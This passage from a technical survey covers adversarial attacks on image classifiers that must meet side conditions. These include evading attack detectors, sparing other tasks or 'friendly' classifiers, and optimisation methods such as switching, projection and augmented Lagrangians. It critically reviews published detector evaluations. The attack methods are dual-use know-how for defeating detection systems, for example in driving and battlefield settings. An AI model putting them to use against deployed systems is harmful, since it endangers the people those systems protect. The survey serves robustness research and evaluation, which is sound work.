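This vector is orthogonal to b, since −1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0. A step of −0.1 × (1, 1) lowers h by 0.2 and leaves g unchanged to first order. When the target is already wrong, the attack instead removes from b the part that lies along a. The projection formula in the 2021 paper has its subscripts swapped. Taken literally, it gives (3, 0), which is parallel to a and still raises g when the attacker steps against it. The accompanying text makes clear that the orthogonal direction is intended.

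In this example the plain sum a + b is also (1, 1), but only because the two gradients happen to have suitable lengths. If g were multiplied by ten, b would be (−10, 10) and the sum would be (−8, 10), while the projected direction would still be (1, 1). A step against the new sum would raise h.

Projection has limits of its own:

- It holds g constant only for very small steps, because the gradient of a neural network changes from point to point.
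- Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD keeps only the sign of each component. The signs of an orthogonal vector are generally not orthogonal, and clipping to the budget can tilt the step further.
- If the gradients are exactly parallel or opposite, nothing is left after the projection.
- If lowering h would also have lowered g, projection throws that benefit away.

Neither method is better in every case. Against one detector, switching succeeded on 83% of inputs and projection on 37.4%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their technique blindly.

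A third possible direction improves both quantities at once. Belavadi and colleagues describe how to find it from the shortest weighted average of the gradients. For a and b above, this average is 0.4a + 0.6b = (0.2, 0.6). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.4, so a small step against it lowers h and g equally fast. If the shortest average has length zero, no direction improves both to first order. In their own attacks on neural networks, Belavadi and colleagues instead used preset weights for simplicity and speed, so those attacks can have the same problems as the weighted sum.

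### Weights that change during the search

Guo and colleagues keep the weighted sum in their attack on street scenes but search for suitable weights. In the manual version, the attacker assigns small negative weights to the tasks to be spared, runs the whole attack, and increases the size of the weight for any spared task that got worse, repeating this until no spared task is worse than before. The number of combinations of weights to try grows quickly with the number of tasks.

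The automatic version adjusts the weights after every PGD step. For each spared task i, with weight wᵢ and loss Lᵢ, the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − λᵢ·(Lᵢ(x′) − Lᵢ(x)),

where λᵢ sets how fast the weight moves. Suppose a task has weight −1 and λᵢ is 0.5. If the attack has raised the task's loss by 0.4, the weight becomes −1.2 and the next step protects the task more. If the loss then drops to 0.1 below its original value, the weight moves back to −1.15. Whenever the condition holds, the algorithm also multiplies λᵢ by a constant between 0 and 1, which damps oscillation. The extra work per step is negligible next to computing the gradients.

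However, the damping is permanent. With a constant of 0.5, ten steps on which the condition holds reduce λᵢ to about a thousandth of its starting value. If a later step breaks the condition, the weight hardly changes. Guo and colleagues also write that adjusting the weights is guaranteed to lead to an optimal solution of the original problem. That is generally true of convex problems, but the three inputs in the table show that it can fail for others, because B is the best input that meets the side condition and no fixed weight selects it.

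*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applies the same idea to conditions on how similar two images look. It changes the image to lower the weighted sum and, at the same time, changes the weights to raise it, so the weight on a failed condition grows. The paper notes that this procedure may not find the solution, because the problem is not convex, and that starting from a reasonably good altered image often helps.

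### Augmented Lagrange multipliers

Augmented Lagrangian methods weight each condition by its Lagrange multiplier, which they estimate during the search. They also add a squared penalty that moves the search towards satisfying the condition while the estimate is still poor.

A problem with one variable shows why both the penalty and the multiplier are useful. An attacker wants the smallest change z to a single feature, and the attack works only if z is at least 1. Minimising ½z² plus a squared penalty ½ρ(1 − z)² gives z = ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.909 for ρ = 10 and 0.990 for ρ = 100, so the attack falls short for any finite ρ. Adding a multiplier term λ(1 − z) corrects this without increasing ρ. The multiplier λ starts at 0 and rises after each minimisation by ρ times the remaining shortfall, 1 − z. With ρ fixed at 10, the first three minimisations give z = 0.909, 0.992 and 0.999, and λ approaches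 its correct value of 1.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, by Nishad and colleagues, uses this method for data whose features must obey rules. It treats the wrong answer as one more condition alongside the rules and minimises the ℓ2 size of the change δ. For one input, the function is

½‖δ‖² + Σⱼ (λⱼζⱼ + ½ρⱼζⱼ²), with ζⱼ = max(gⱼ, −λⱼ/ρⱼ),

where gⱼ is positive when condition j fails. The algorithm runs as follows.

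1. Change δ by a small step that lowers the whole function.
2. Add ρⱼζⱼ to each multiplier λⱼ. This raises the multiplier of a condition that fails and lowers that of a condition that holds, but never below zero.
3. At regular intervals, multiply ρⱼ by a fixed factor above 1 for each condition that still fails, up to a cap such as 10,000.
4. After a set number of steps, return the best change found along the way.

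The paper's main version searches for a universal perturbation, a single change that works when added to many inputs. Each input has its own multipliers and penalties, and the best change is the one with the highest joint success rate on the inputs used in the search.

The maximum in ζⱼ keeps ζⱼ from falling further once condition j holds by more than λⱼ/ρⱼ, which limits how much of the perturbation is wasted on that condition. With λⱼ = 1 and ρⱼ = 10 for both conditions, and changes of equal size, the three inputs in the table get totals of 0.10, −0.10 and 0.10, so B now has the lowest.

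Nishad and colleagues minimise the size of the change instead of setting a budget. To compare their method with others at a fixed budget, they shrink any change that exceeds that budget. Shrinking can break a rule or make the classifier correct again, so the final check has to come afterwards.

Rony and colleagues say the textbook version of this method is too slow for attacks because it nearly completes a minimisation before each update of the multiplier. They updated the multiplier at every step instead. This made it jump to very high values, so they smoothed it by averaging, with 90% weight on the old value and 10% on the new estimate. On one handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the ℓ2 size of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71. Their method handles only one condition, that the target be wrong, but it works with many distances, including measures of visual similarity that have no simple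 projection.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) replaces the missing projection with a learned one. The attack alternates between several PGD steps and several steps of a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data. During the diffusion steps, a gradient moves the input closer to meeting the constraints. Unlike clipping, this doesn't guarantee that the input meets them, so the attacker still has to check the result.

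### General constraint languages

The methods so far require someone to write each condition as a function. *CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that builds the function from a logical statement. A user can compare constants and differentiable functions of a network's inputs, internal values and outputs, and join the comparisons with "and" and "or". The tool translates each comparison into a loss that is zero when the comparison is true. It adds the losses for "and", so the result is zero only when both comparisons are true, and multiplies them for "or", so the result is zero when either is true. For example, losses of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.5 for "and" and 0.06 for "or".

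The search starts from a random input that satisfies any input limits. At each step it adds the gradients of this constraint loss and the classification loss, then moves the input in the direction opposite to their sum. It stops when the network gives the desired label and the constraint loss is zero, or returns "incomplete" if time runs out. The tool also tries several inputs at once and adds a little noise to escape local minima.

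A flexible language for stating conditions does not improve the search. Each step still adds the gradients of the classification loss and the constraint loss with equal weight. Conditions that already hold add nothing to the constraint loss, so its gradient comes only from violated conditions, but the classification loss still affects the step after the label is right. Nagisetty and colleagues suggest that separate weights might help, but those weights would again have to be chosen.

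They tested CGDTest on image classifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per run. A tool's score is the total seconds it spent on solved runs plus 1,200 for each unsolved run, so lower is better. For ordinary attacks within an ℓ∞ budget, CGDTest scored 18,476, slightly worse than AutoAttack's 17,459. For what they call disguised examples, where the true label has to be the network's second choice, CGDTest scored 143,011 and the next best tool 606,400. Random search scored 780,000, exactly the score for 650 failures. CGDTest's score allows at most 119 failures, so it must have solved at least 531 of the 650 runs.

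CGDTest's large lead on disguised examples is partly due to the methods it was compared with. AutoAttack and the other gradient-based attacks could not handle the condition, so the comparison was with random search, a genetic algorithm and verification tools, which can also try to prove that no such input exists. The experiment doesn't compare CGDTest with switching, projection or multipliers. The condition is also loose, because it doesn't limit the size of the change and the second-ranked label can have a very low probability.

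*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* takes a different general approach and adapts an existing solver for constrained problems. The solver requires functions to be differentiable only almost everywhere, and it chooses its step size by testing several. To save time, the method merges the separate pixel limits into one constraint. It also reports how badly the final input violates the constraints and how close the search came to a stationary point, where no small move gives an improvement to first order.

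### What a failed search means

Several checks can help tell whether a search failed because no suitable input exists or because the optimiser missed it.

An attack should test every requirement at every step and save the best input that meets them all. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD implementations in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last input of the search, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. This flaw matters more with a side condition, because a search that switches between goals may meet both requirements at one step and fail one at the next.

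**Some searches need more steps.** Pintor and colleagues track the lowest loss so far and treat a search as unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. Two published evaluations that others later overturned used only 7 and 10 steps. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* found that AutoAttack's default limits stopped many searches too early and the number of steps needed varied from image to image.

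If the search is stuck at a stationary point, more steps will not help, but restarting from a different point or using a different method might. If the solver reports whether it has reached a stationary point, the tester can decide whether to run more steps or try one of these changes.

**Comparing nested problems can reveal a failing optimiser.** If the success rate falls when the budget grows or a side condition is removed, the optimiser is at fault. This inference works only because the new problem allows every solution of the old one. Khan and colleagues found, with four classifiers of digits, that the average change got smaller as they attacked more of the classifiers and protected fewer. They suggested that their searches were far from optimal, but these problems are not nested, so a perfect search could give the same pattern. In the earlier linear example with margins of 1 and 0.2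 and a cosine of 0.8, misleading both classifiers takes a change of length 1, while misleading the target and protecting the other takes 1.41.

An ordinary attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can turn the image into a member of another class. Pintor and colleagues use this to test for searches that get stuck. With a side condition, the test works only if a solution is known to exist. For example, two identical classifiers never disagree, so no change, however large, can mislead one and spare the other. If the tester has a real image on which the two classifiers give the required answers, a solution exists and an unlimited search should find one.

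Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by modifying the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checking whether the attack finds one. They replace only the network's last layer. Around each image, they sample some points well inside the budget and others at its edge, and train the new layer to separate the two groups perfectly. This makes every sampled point at the edge a valid adversarial example.

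When the defence includes a detector, they plant only edge points that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass if the detector rarely rejects anything, so they run a second test in which the attack must find points that the detector rejects. The same pair of tests would suit two classifiers. The planted points would leave the second classifier's answer unchanged in one test and change it in the other.

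Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed because the original attack found a planted solution for fewer than 95% of images. One attack found them for only 4%. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found a planted solution every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

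Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing does not prove that an attack is good. One of them passed because the planted solutions were so easy to find that random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. Testers should therefore report the success rate of random sampling too. An attack that fails the test can still be useful, since four of the improved attacks failed it although they had broken the defences.

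For small networks of certain kinds, mixed-integer programming can prove that no solution exists, which none of the checks above can do. It describes the network with linear constraints and some variables that can only be 0 or 1, for example to record which units are active. A second classifier adds more constraints of the same kind. The solver returns either an altered input that meets every requirement or a proof that there is none. Running the ordinary search on the same networks shows how often it misses solutions that exist, although it may miss more on larger networks.

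## Experiments with a second model that flags attacks

A defence that includes a detector adds a side condition, because an attack must also avoid being flagged. The protection that published detectors appear to give has depended heavily on how testers searched for attacks.

### SafetyNet and the two kinds of attack

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) already distinguished attacks that ignore the detector (type I) from attacks that take it into account (type II). A type I attack only has to make the classifier wrong, while a type II attack must also avoid rejection.

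SafetyNet's detector takes the activations from a late layer of the classifier and rounds each one to two or four levels. A support vector machine then compares the resulting code with codes from its training examples. Lu and colleagues relied on the rounding to make type II attacks difficult, because it leaves an attacker almost no gradient to follow.

In one experiment, the system checked whether a photograph and its depth map showed a real scene, and the attacker could alter only the depth map. Without an attack, the system accepted 9.7% of fake scenes. A type I attack based on gradients raised this only to 9.9%, so testing with type I attacks alone would have made the system look almost immune. A type II attack raised it to 16.3%.

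Lu and colleagues also noticed that the classifier tended to have low confidence on images that escaped the detector. They added a rule that rejects an image if the runner-up class has more than a quarter of the winning class's probability. On CIFAR-10, this rule rejected 7% of clean images and between 44% and 63% of type II attacks, depending on the attack method. An attacker who knew the rule could make high confidence another condition of the search, although Lu and colleagues found that more confident adversarial examples were also easier to detect.

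Bryniarski and colleagues note that attacks have since kept breaking defences designed to make gradients hard to find. They did not attack SafetyNet, but they did attack a detector that, like SafetyNet, used a rounding step with no useful gradient. They replaced that step with a smooth approximation and followed the approximation's gradient.

### Four detectors, attacked again

Bryniarski and colleagues chose four detectors from leading security and machine-learning conferences that no one had yet broken.

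- The trapdoor detector looks for internal activations that resemble those caused by patterns planted in the classifier during training.
- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network to recognise attacks from the activations of the classifier's dense layers.
- The sensitivity-inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a twin that sees a transformed version of the image, and flags images on which their predictions differ too much.
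- The steganalysis detector uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding messages hidden in images.

The table shows attack success at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 2.5 out of 255. Switching and projection are the two search methods that Bryniarski and colleagues designed to avoid perturbation waste. SR@5 is the success rate when the detector wrongly rejects 5% of clean images, and SR@50 is the success rate when it wrongly rejects 50%.

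| Detector | Benchmark | Original evaluation | Projection, SR@5 | Switching, SR@5 | Better method, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

At the more common budget of 8/255, the better method reached an SR@5 of 100% against all four.

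The last column shows why the false-alarm rate has to be held constant. The same attack method succeeds against dense-layer analysis on 83% of images at one threshold and 44.1% at a stricter one, but the stricter threshold also rejects half of all legitimate images.

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% may be too high in practice. A service that receives a million ordinary images a day would reject 50,000 of them. Lowering the rate would require a higher threshold, which can only make the attacker's task easier.

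The results are convincing for several reasons. The attacks were targeted, meaning each had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Each attack on CIFAR-10 took only a few minutes on one graphics processor. The designers of the trapdoor detector and of dense-layer analysis also confirmed that the altered images evaded detection.

The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector after finding the designers' code hard to use. They replaced its original ensemble of statistical classifiers with a small neural network and left out a more complex set of pixel statistics that the designers had also proposed. Their attack shows that the simpler pixel statistics don't reliably reveal adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that the original ensemble would have failed as often.

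The table also doesn't show how much switching and projection improve on a weighted sum, because Bryniarski and colleagues compared their results with the designers' own figures, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum against the same detectors. The new search methods probably explain part of the increase, but a more thorough search using a weighted sum might also have beaten the designers' figures.

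### Training the detector on joint attacks

One response is to train the detector on the kind of attack that broke earlier detectors. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, tried this with six network architectures, using each as both a classifier and a detector. They left the classifiers unchanged, so training the detectors could not reduce the classifiers' accuracy on clean images.

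The detectors first learned to perfectly recognise images from ordinary PGD attacks on the classifier. Switching and projection attacks still fooled them, with average SR@5 values of 84% to 99% across CIFAR-10, SVHN's house numbers and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Lapid and colleagues then trained the detectors for another 20 passes through the data, generating new projection attacks against the current detector as they went. At a budget of 16/255, average success fell to 1% for projection and 2% for switching on CIFAR-10, and to zero for both on the other two datasets. The least robust detector still missed 6% of switching attacks.

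This is a large improvement against the methods that had broken earlier detectors, and it extends to switching, which Lapid and colleagues did not use in training. But their results at other budgets suggest that the attacks were too weak, because they generally succeeded more often at smaller budgets, with SR@5 reaching 17%. Any perturbation allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one, so for the detector with the 17% result, the true success rate at 16/255 must be at least 17%.

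The step size may be part of the problem. The attacks changed each pixel value by 0.03 per step, almost half the full budget of 16/255, and steps that large can jump over small regions where both conditions hold. Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's loss levelled off after a few steps at a much higher value than before the extra training. They took this as a sign of robustness, but the loss could also level off this way because the search was stuck.

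Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification gives another reason for doubt. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers had 94.2% accuracy on clean images, and no attack succeeded when its detector was set to a 5% false-alarm rate. These figures imply at least 89% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. By the reduction, they also imply a slow classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the best known classifier reaches 75.28%. A better attack would probably succeed more often, although Lapid and colleagues may instead have found the basis for a far more robust classifier.

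### Checking that two vision tasks agree

A system that already runs several models on each image can use disagreement between them as a warning of an attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) tested this on photographs from the BDD100k driving benchmark. One model draws boxes around objects, and another traces their outlines. The two models agree on an object if they give it roughly the same location and the same label.

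Let a be the share of the first model's objects that have a match in the second model's output, and b the share of the second model's objects that have a match in the first's. The consistency score is

C = 2ab/(a + b).

If 8 of the first model's 10 objects match 8 of the second model's 16, then a is 0.8, b is 0.5 and C is about 0.62. The system flags an image if C falls below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues compared four attacks at a budget of 16/255. The accuracy figures below are mean average precision, a standard score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects.

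| Attack | Accuracy of boxes | Accuracy of outlines | Average C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Boxes only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Outlines only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both, ignoring consistency | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with a term for consistency | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Fooling both models isn't enough to avoid detection, because they tend to make different mistakes. The last attack therefore maximised

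β · (similarity of the two outputs) + (1 − β) · (loss of the first model + loss of the second).

This is a weighted sum, and Chen and colleagues tried several values of the weight β. Detection became harder as β rose, but the detector still had an AUC of 0.95 at β = 0.995. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

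An AUC is not measured at a fixed false-alarm rate, so it doesn't determine SR@5. In the extreme case, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 could miss every attack at any false-alarm rate below 5%, if 5% of clean images looked more suspicious than all the attacked ones and the other 95% looked less suspicious. The real detection rate is probably much higher, but the AUC alone can't rule this case out.

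The attack's objective was also slightly off, because it increased the similarity of the models' raw proposals, while the detector compares the final objects left after each model has removed duplicates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better loss function might improve the attack.

The attack also tried to ruin both models' output across the whole image, which is a broader aim than a real attacker might have and tends to create many mismatched objects. An attacker who wants a car to miss one pedestrian could try to hide that pedestrian from both models and leave everything else alone, but the experiments don't include this attack. The score C counts only objects that at least one model reports, so it would not fall if both models missed the same pedestrian.

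### Ensembles that change with every frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses disagreement, but between varied copies of a single model. It protects the model that finds objects in a self-driving car's camera images. For each video frame, it generates ten copies of the model from random numbers and gives each one a differently shuffled version of the image. It keeps the uncertain detections on which the copies disagree most, so that it can recover a stop sign that only some of them miss. It does not reject suspicious frames.

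The attacker puts a printed patch on a stop sign. The attack succeeds if the system misses the sign, mislabels it or gets its location wrong. In one test, the patch was designed against the undefended model and added to photographs digitally. It succeeded 72.8% of the time against that model and 19.5% against the full system.

Wu and colleagues then tested two adaptive attacks. The attacker knew how the system generated its copies but not the random numbers it would use, so the attacker made surrogate copies to practise on. The first attack minimised the average visibility of the sign to the undefended model and the surrogates. Its success rate against the full system rose to 25.7% with two surrogates but fell to 15.3% with ten.

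This fall is surprising, since the real system also uses ten copies and a larger sample should represent it better. The patch made with ten surrogates was also much less effective against the undefended model. It succeeded 22.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the patch made with two. Wu and colleagues conclude that a larger ensemble makes the attacker's optimisation harder. But an attacker can choose whichever patch works better, so 25.7% is the more relevant figure, and a better search could raise it.

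Wu and colleagues' second attack added a penalty for disagreement between the surrogates, to make the system less likely to recover the sign. They tried six weights for the penalty, from 0.1 to 100, with two surrogates, and each made the attack less successful against the full system than it was without the penalty. They attribute this to a conflict between hiding the sign and making the models respond alike.

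The attacker can meet both goals at once, because if every copy gives the sign a score near zero, the sign is hidden and the copies agree. Earlier in the search, however, some copies still detect the sign and others don't. The search can then reduce disagreement by raising the sign's score on the copies that miss it, which works against the attacker. A weighted sum can get stuck this way even after the tester has tried several weights. Wu and colleagues did not try switching or projection, so their experiment shows that this penalty did not help, but it does not show that the two goals are incompatible.

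The defence also failed to stop a substantial share of attacks that were not designed to beat the ensemble. In a test with a camera on a moving vehicle, two versions of the patch succeeded on 76% and 72% of frames without the defence and on 31% and 22% with it.

### Adaptive attacks in USAD and GraphRectify

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a whole batch of images at once, partly because detecting individual adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. It combines two statistics that compare the batch with a reference set of clean images. One measures how widely the classifier's internal features spread across the batch, and the other measures how those features vary when the defender adds random noise to each image.

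To set the threshold, the method repeatedly shuffles the batch and the reference images together, splits them again and recalculates the statistic. It flags the batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the recalculated values. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches if the reference images represent the clean images the system normally receives.

The adaptive attack is a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic the defence uses. Zhou and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, with batches containing only attacked images. The table gives the share of batches that each test flagged.

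| Statistic | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread of features | adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | ordinary PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Response to noise | adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both combined | adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

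Of the two statistics, the one that worked better against ordinary attacks was easier to evade. Combining them made evasion much harder, because the attacker then had to disguise both the spread of the features and their response to noise.

These results cover only one way of combining the attacker's goals, without a range of penalty weights or a comparison with switching or projection. The detection rates are therefore upper limits on what the test would achieve against a better attack. The table also doesn't show how many of the adaptive images still fooled the classifier, so the joint success rate is unknown, and some of the images that escaped detection may have been harmless.

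An attacker may also be able to mix altered images with normal ones. USAD flagged 90% of 50-image batches when two-fifths of the images came from an ordinary PGD attack, but only 35% when one-fifth did. Zhou and colleagues say that reliable detection needs much larger batches when attacks are rare. USAD may therefore warn an operator about a sustained attack, but one altered image among many normal ones could easily go undetected.

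*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests whether a detector still works after its owner replaces the classifier. A detector that reads a classifier's internal activations usually stops working when the classifier changes, because the new network represents images differently. GraphRectify keeps the main part of the old detector and trains a small adapter that translates the new activations into a form the detector can use.

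Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on three image benchmarks and three changes of classifier. They used four attacks, each with a budget of 8/255, that targeted the new classifier and the detector together.

- FGSM, a one-step attack, used the whole budget in a single move.
- PGD took 20 steps.
- A third attack took 40 steps and used the gap between the classifier's scores as its loss.
- The longest attack took 100 steps, reduced its step size on a schedule and kept the best image found.

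These four attacks are a broader set than many detector papers use, and keeping the best image avoids a common flaw in PGD implementations. But the attacks differ mainly in their steps and loss functions, and none uses switching or projection. If a joint loss causes perturbation waste, a longer search may not help.

GraphRectify had a higher average AUC across all the experiments than a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier, although training from scratch was competitive when very little data was available. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave both detectors the same attacks, so the result is reasonable evidence that part of a detector can carry over to a new classifier. It is much weaker evidence about security, because both detectors could fail against a better joint attack, and an average AUC doesn't measure the share of images that would fool the classifier and escape detection at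 a fixed false-alarm rate.

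## Experiments in which other tasks or models must be unaffected

An attacker may want to keep other models' outputs unchanged even when none of those models checks for attacks. Ordinary attacks often change those outputs too. Belavadi and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict gender, age and whether someone is wearing glasses from photographs of celebrities, then ran PGD against one classifier at a time. With an ℓ2 budget of 4, the attack on the gender classifier cut its accuracy from 93.76% to 3.73%. The same altered photographs cut the glasses classifier's accuracy from 98.69% to 88.42% and the age classifier's from 85.7% to 64.05%.

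### Protecting chosen classifiers

Their multi-concept attack adds a term to the search that rewards correct answers from the protected classifiers. The table shows attacks on the gender classifier, with and without protection for the glasses classifier. The last column gives the range of joint success rates possible given the two accuracies.

| Attack on gender | Budget | Gender accuracy | Glasses accuracy | Joint success rate |
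|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ2, 4 | 3.73% | 88.42% | 84.69% to 88.42% |
| Glasses protected | ℓ2, 4 | 15.31% | 99.6% | 84.29% to 84.69% |
| Ordinary | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% | 50.45% | 50.45% |
| Glasses protected | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% | 82.28% | 82.28% |

At the ℓ2 budget, protection didn't raise the joint success rate. It prevented collateral damage to the glasses classifier on about 11% of the photographs, but the attack on gender failed on about 12% more of them. At the ℓ∞ budget, which allows much larger changes, the ordinary attack did far more collateral damage, and protection raised the joint rate by 32 percentage points.

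An attack doesn't protect classifiers left out of its search. When the ℓ∞ attack protected only the glasses classifier, age accuracy fell to 41.39%. When an attack on the glasses classifier protected both the gender and age classifiers, age accuracy rose from 85.7% to 99.7%, because the search used the true labels and corrected the age classifier's mistakes. The age classifier must therefore have changed its answer on at least 14% of the photographs. Anyone comparing its answers before and after the attack would notice the changes, but someone checking only its accuracy would see no sign of a problem.

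Belavadi and colleagues are motivated by privacy: someone might want to post a profile picture that defeats a classifier of sexual orientation but still works with a smile detector. Lowering a yes-or-no classifier's accuracy to near chance would hide the answer better than lowering it to 0%, because an operator who suspects the alteration can reverse an answer that is always wrong.

### Friend-safe attacks

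*Friend-safe evasion attack* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a battlefield where both sides use image classifiers. The attack alters an image so that the enemy's classifier mislabels it but the friendly classifier still labels it correctly. It searches for a change that lowers both the probability that the enemy's classifier is right and the probability that the friendly one is wrong. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the enemy's classifier on 100% of images, and the friendly classifier kept 100% accuracy.

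*Face Friend-Safe Adversarial Example on Face Recognition System* (2019) applied the idea to FaceNet, a widely used face recogniser. It reports 92.2% attack success and 91.4% friend accuracy. If both figures cover the same images, between 83.6% and 91.4% of those images met both goals. The attack only needs to make the enemy recogniser name the wrong person, which Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020) call dodging in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*.

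Both friend-safe attacks minimise the size of the change instead of keeping it within a fixed budget. Their high success rates show that the two recognisers can give different outputs for the same altered image, but not how often this would happen within a small fixed budget.

### Sparing the other tasks of one network

Separate classifiers may rely on quite different features, but the tasks of a single multi-task network share most of their layers, so an attack on one task might also damage the others. Guo and colleagues tested whether an attacker can prevent this damage by requiring that the other tasks' losses not increase.

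The experiments used two benchmarks, NYUv2 and Cityscapes. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes, and its network labels each pixel (segmentation) and estimates depth and surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face). The Cityscapes network does segmentation, part segmentation (labeling the parts of objects) and disparity estimation. Each task was the target in turn.

The next table gives the NYUv2 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for the version of the attack that adjusts its penalty weights automatically. Higher segmentation scores and lower values of the two errors are better.

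| Target | Attack | Segmentation | Depth error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Segmentation | ordinary | 17.04 | 63.80 | 30.97 |
| Segmentation | constrained | 18.33 | 37.45 | 23.31 |
| Depth | ordinary | 24.15 | 167.40 | 34.39 |
| Depth | constrained | 47.67 | 168.69 | 23.36 |
| Normals | ordinary | 28.88 | 71.44 | 53.88 |
| Normals | constrained | 46.98 | 39.58 | 53.87 |

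Under the condition that depth estimates get no worse, the attack on segmentation did nearly as much damage as the ordinary attack. Depth estimates became slightly better than on clean images, which suggests that part of the perturbation was wasted on an improvement the condition did not require.

The condition weakened the attack more at larger budgets. At 8/255, the ordinary attack raised depth error to 240.52 and the constrained one to 225.11. At an ℓ2 budget of 10, the figures were 290.69 and 251.15. One likely reason is that a larger change also disturbs the other outputs more, and the constrained attack then has to undo this.

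Guo and colleagues also attacked networks after adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand attacks by including altered images in its training data. The attacks could still preserve the other tasks, but doing so sometimes weakened their effect on the targeted task much more than it had on undefended networks. On NYUv2 at an ℓ2 budget of 5, the ordinary attack cut the segmentation score to 25.65 and the constrained one only to 34.20, a gap of 8.6 points, compared with 4.7 on the undefended network. On Cityscapes at 2/255, the ordinary attack cut the score to 33.21 and the constrained one to 42.09. At 4/255 the scores were nearly equal, at 30.98 and 31.22.

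Adversarial training may make the tasks depend on more of the same features. In the linear analysis, a side condition weakens an attack more when the two outputs respond to the same changes in the input. But a weak search could also produce these gaps. One set of constrained attacks on the adversarially trained Cityscapes network lowered the segmentation score to 30.29 at 4/255 but only to 32.56 at 8/255. If both attacks were run on the same network, the search at 8/255 missed the better solution found at 4/255, which was also within its limit.

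Guo and colleagues list identical scores on clean images for the adversarially trained and undefended networks, although adversarial training normally changes these scores. It is therefore unclear how much the attacks damaged the adversarially trained networks, or whether the other tasks kept their original performance.

### A condition that seems to help the attacker

On Cityscapes, the constrained attack often did more damage to the target than the ordinary attack.

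| Target and measure | Clean | Ordinary, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Constrained, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Ordinary, ℓ2 10 | Constrained, ℓ2 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation score | 54.20 | 20.48 | 17.08 | 10.52 | 14.25 |
| Part segmentation score | 51.82 | 21.69 | 18.19 | 9.86 | 13.49 |
| Disparity error | 81.51 | 490.15 | 644.12 | 1,611.60 | 1,026.31 |

The constrained attack was stronger on all three tasks under the ℓ∞ budget, and also at 2/255 and 8/255. It was weaker on all three under the ℓ2 budget.

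If an exact search maximised the score, it could not produce the ℓ∞ pattern, because removing a condition never weakens the best attack.

Part of the explanation may be that the attack maximises a loss, while the table reports a different score. Segmentation networks usually train on cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network gives each pixel's true label. Suppose there are only two labels. Lowering the true label's probability from 10% to 0.1% at one pixel adds 4.6 to the loss, but that pixel was already wrong, so the segmentation score doesn't change. Lowering it from 60% to 40% at another pixel adds only 0.4 but creates a new error. The ordinary attack may therefore reach a higher loss with fewer wrong pixels.

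This explanation works less well for disparity, because networks commonly train on the absolute error itself. If this network did, its loss is the same quantity as the reported error, and the ordinary attack's search was too weak, since it stopped at 490 when an error of at least 644 was possible. A version with manually chosen weights reached 680.

The ℓ2 results show that the condition doesn't generally make attacks stronger. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and the extra loss terms may have happened to steer it away from a poor local peak. More steps and restarts would test this explanation. One could also start the ordinary search from the constrained attack's final image and keep the best result, which could not be worse than the constrained attack's.

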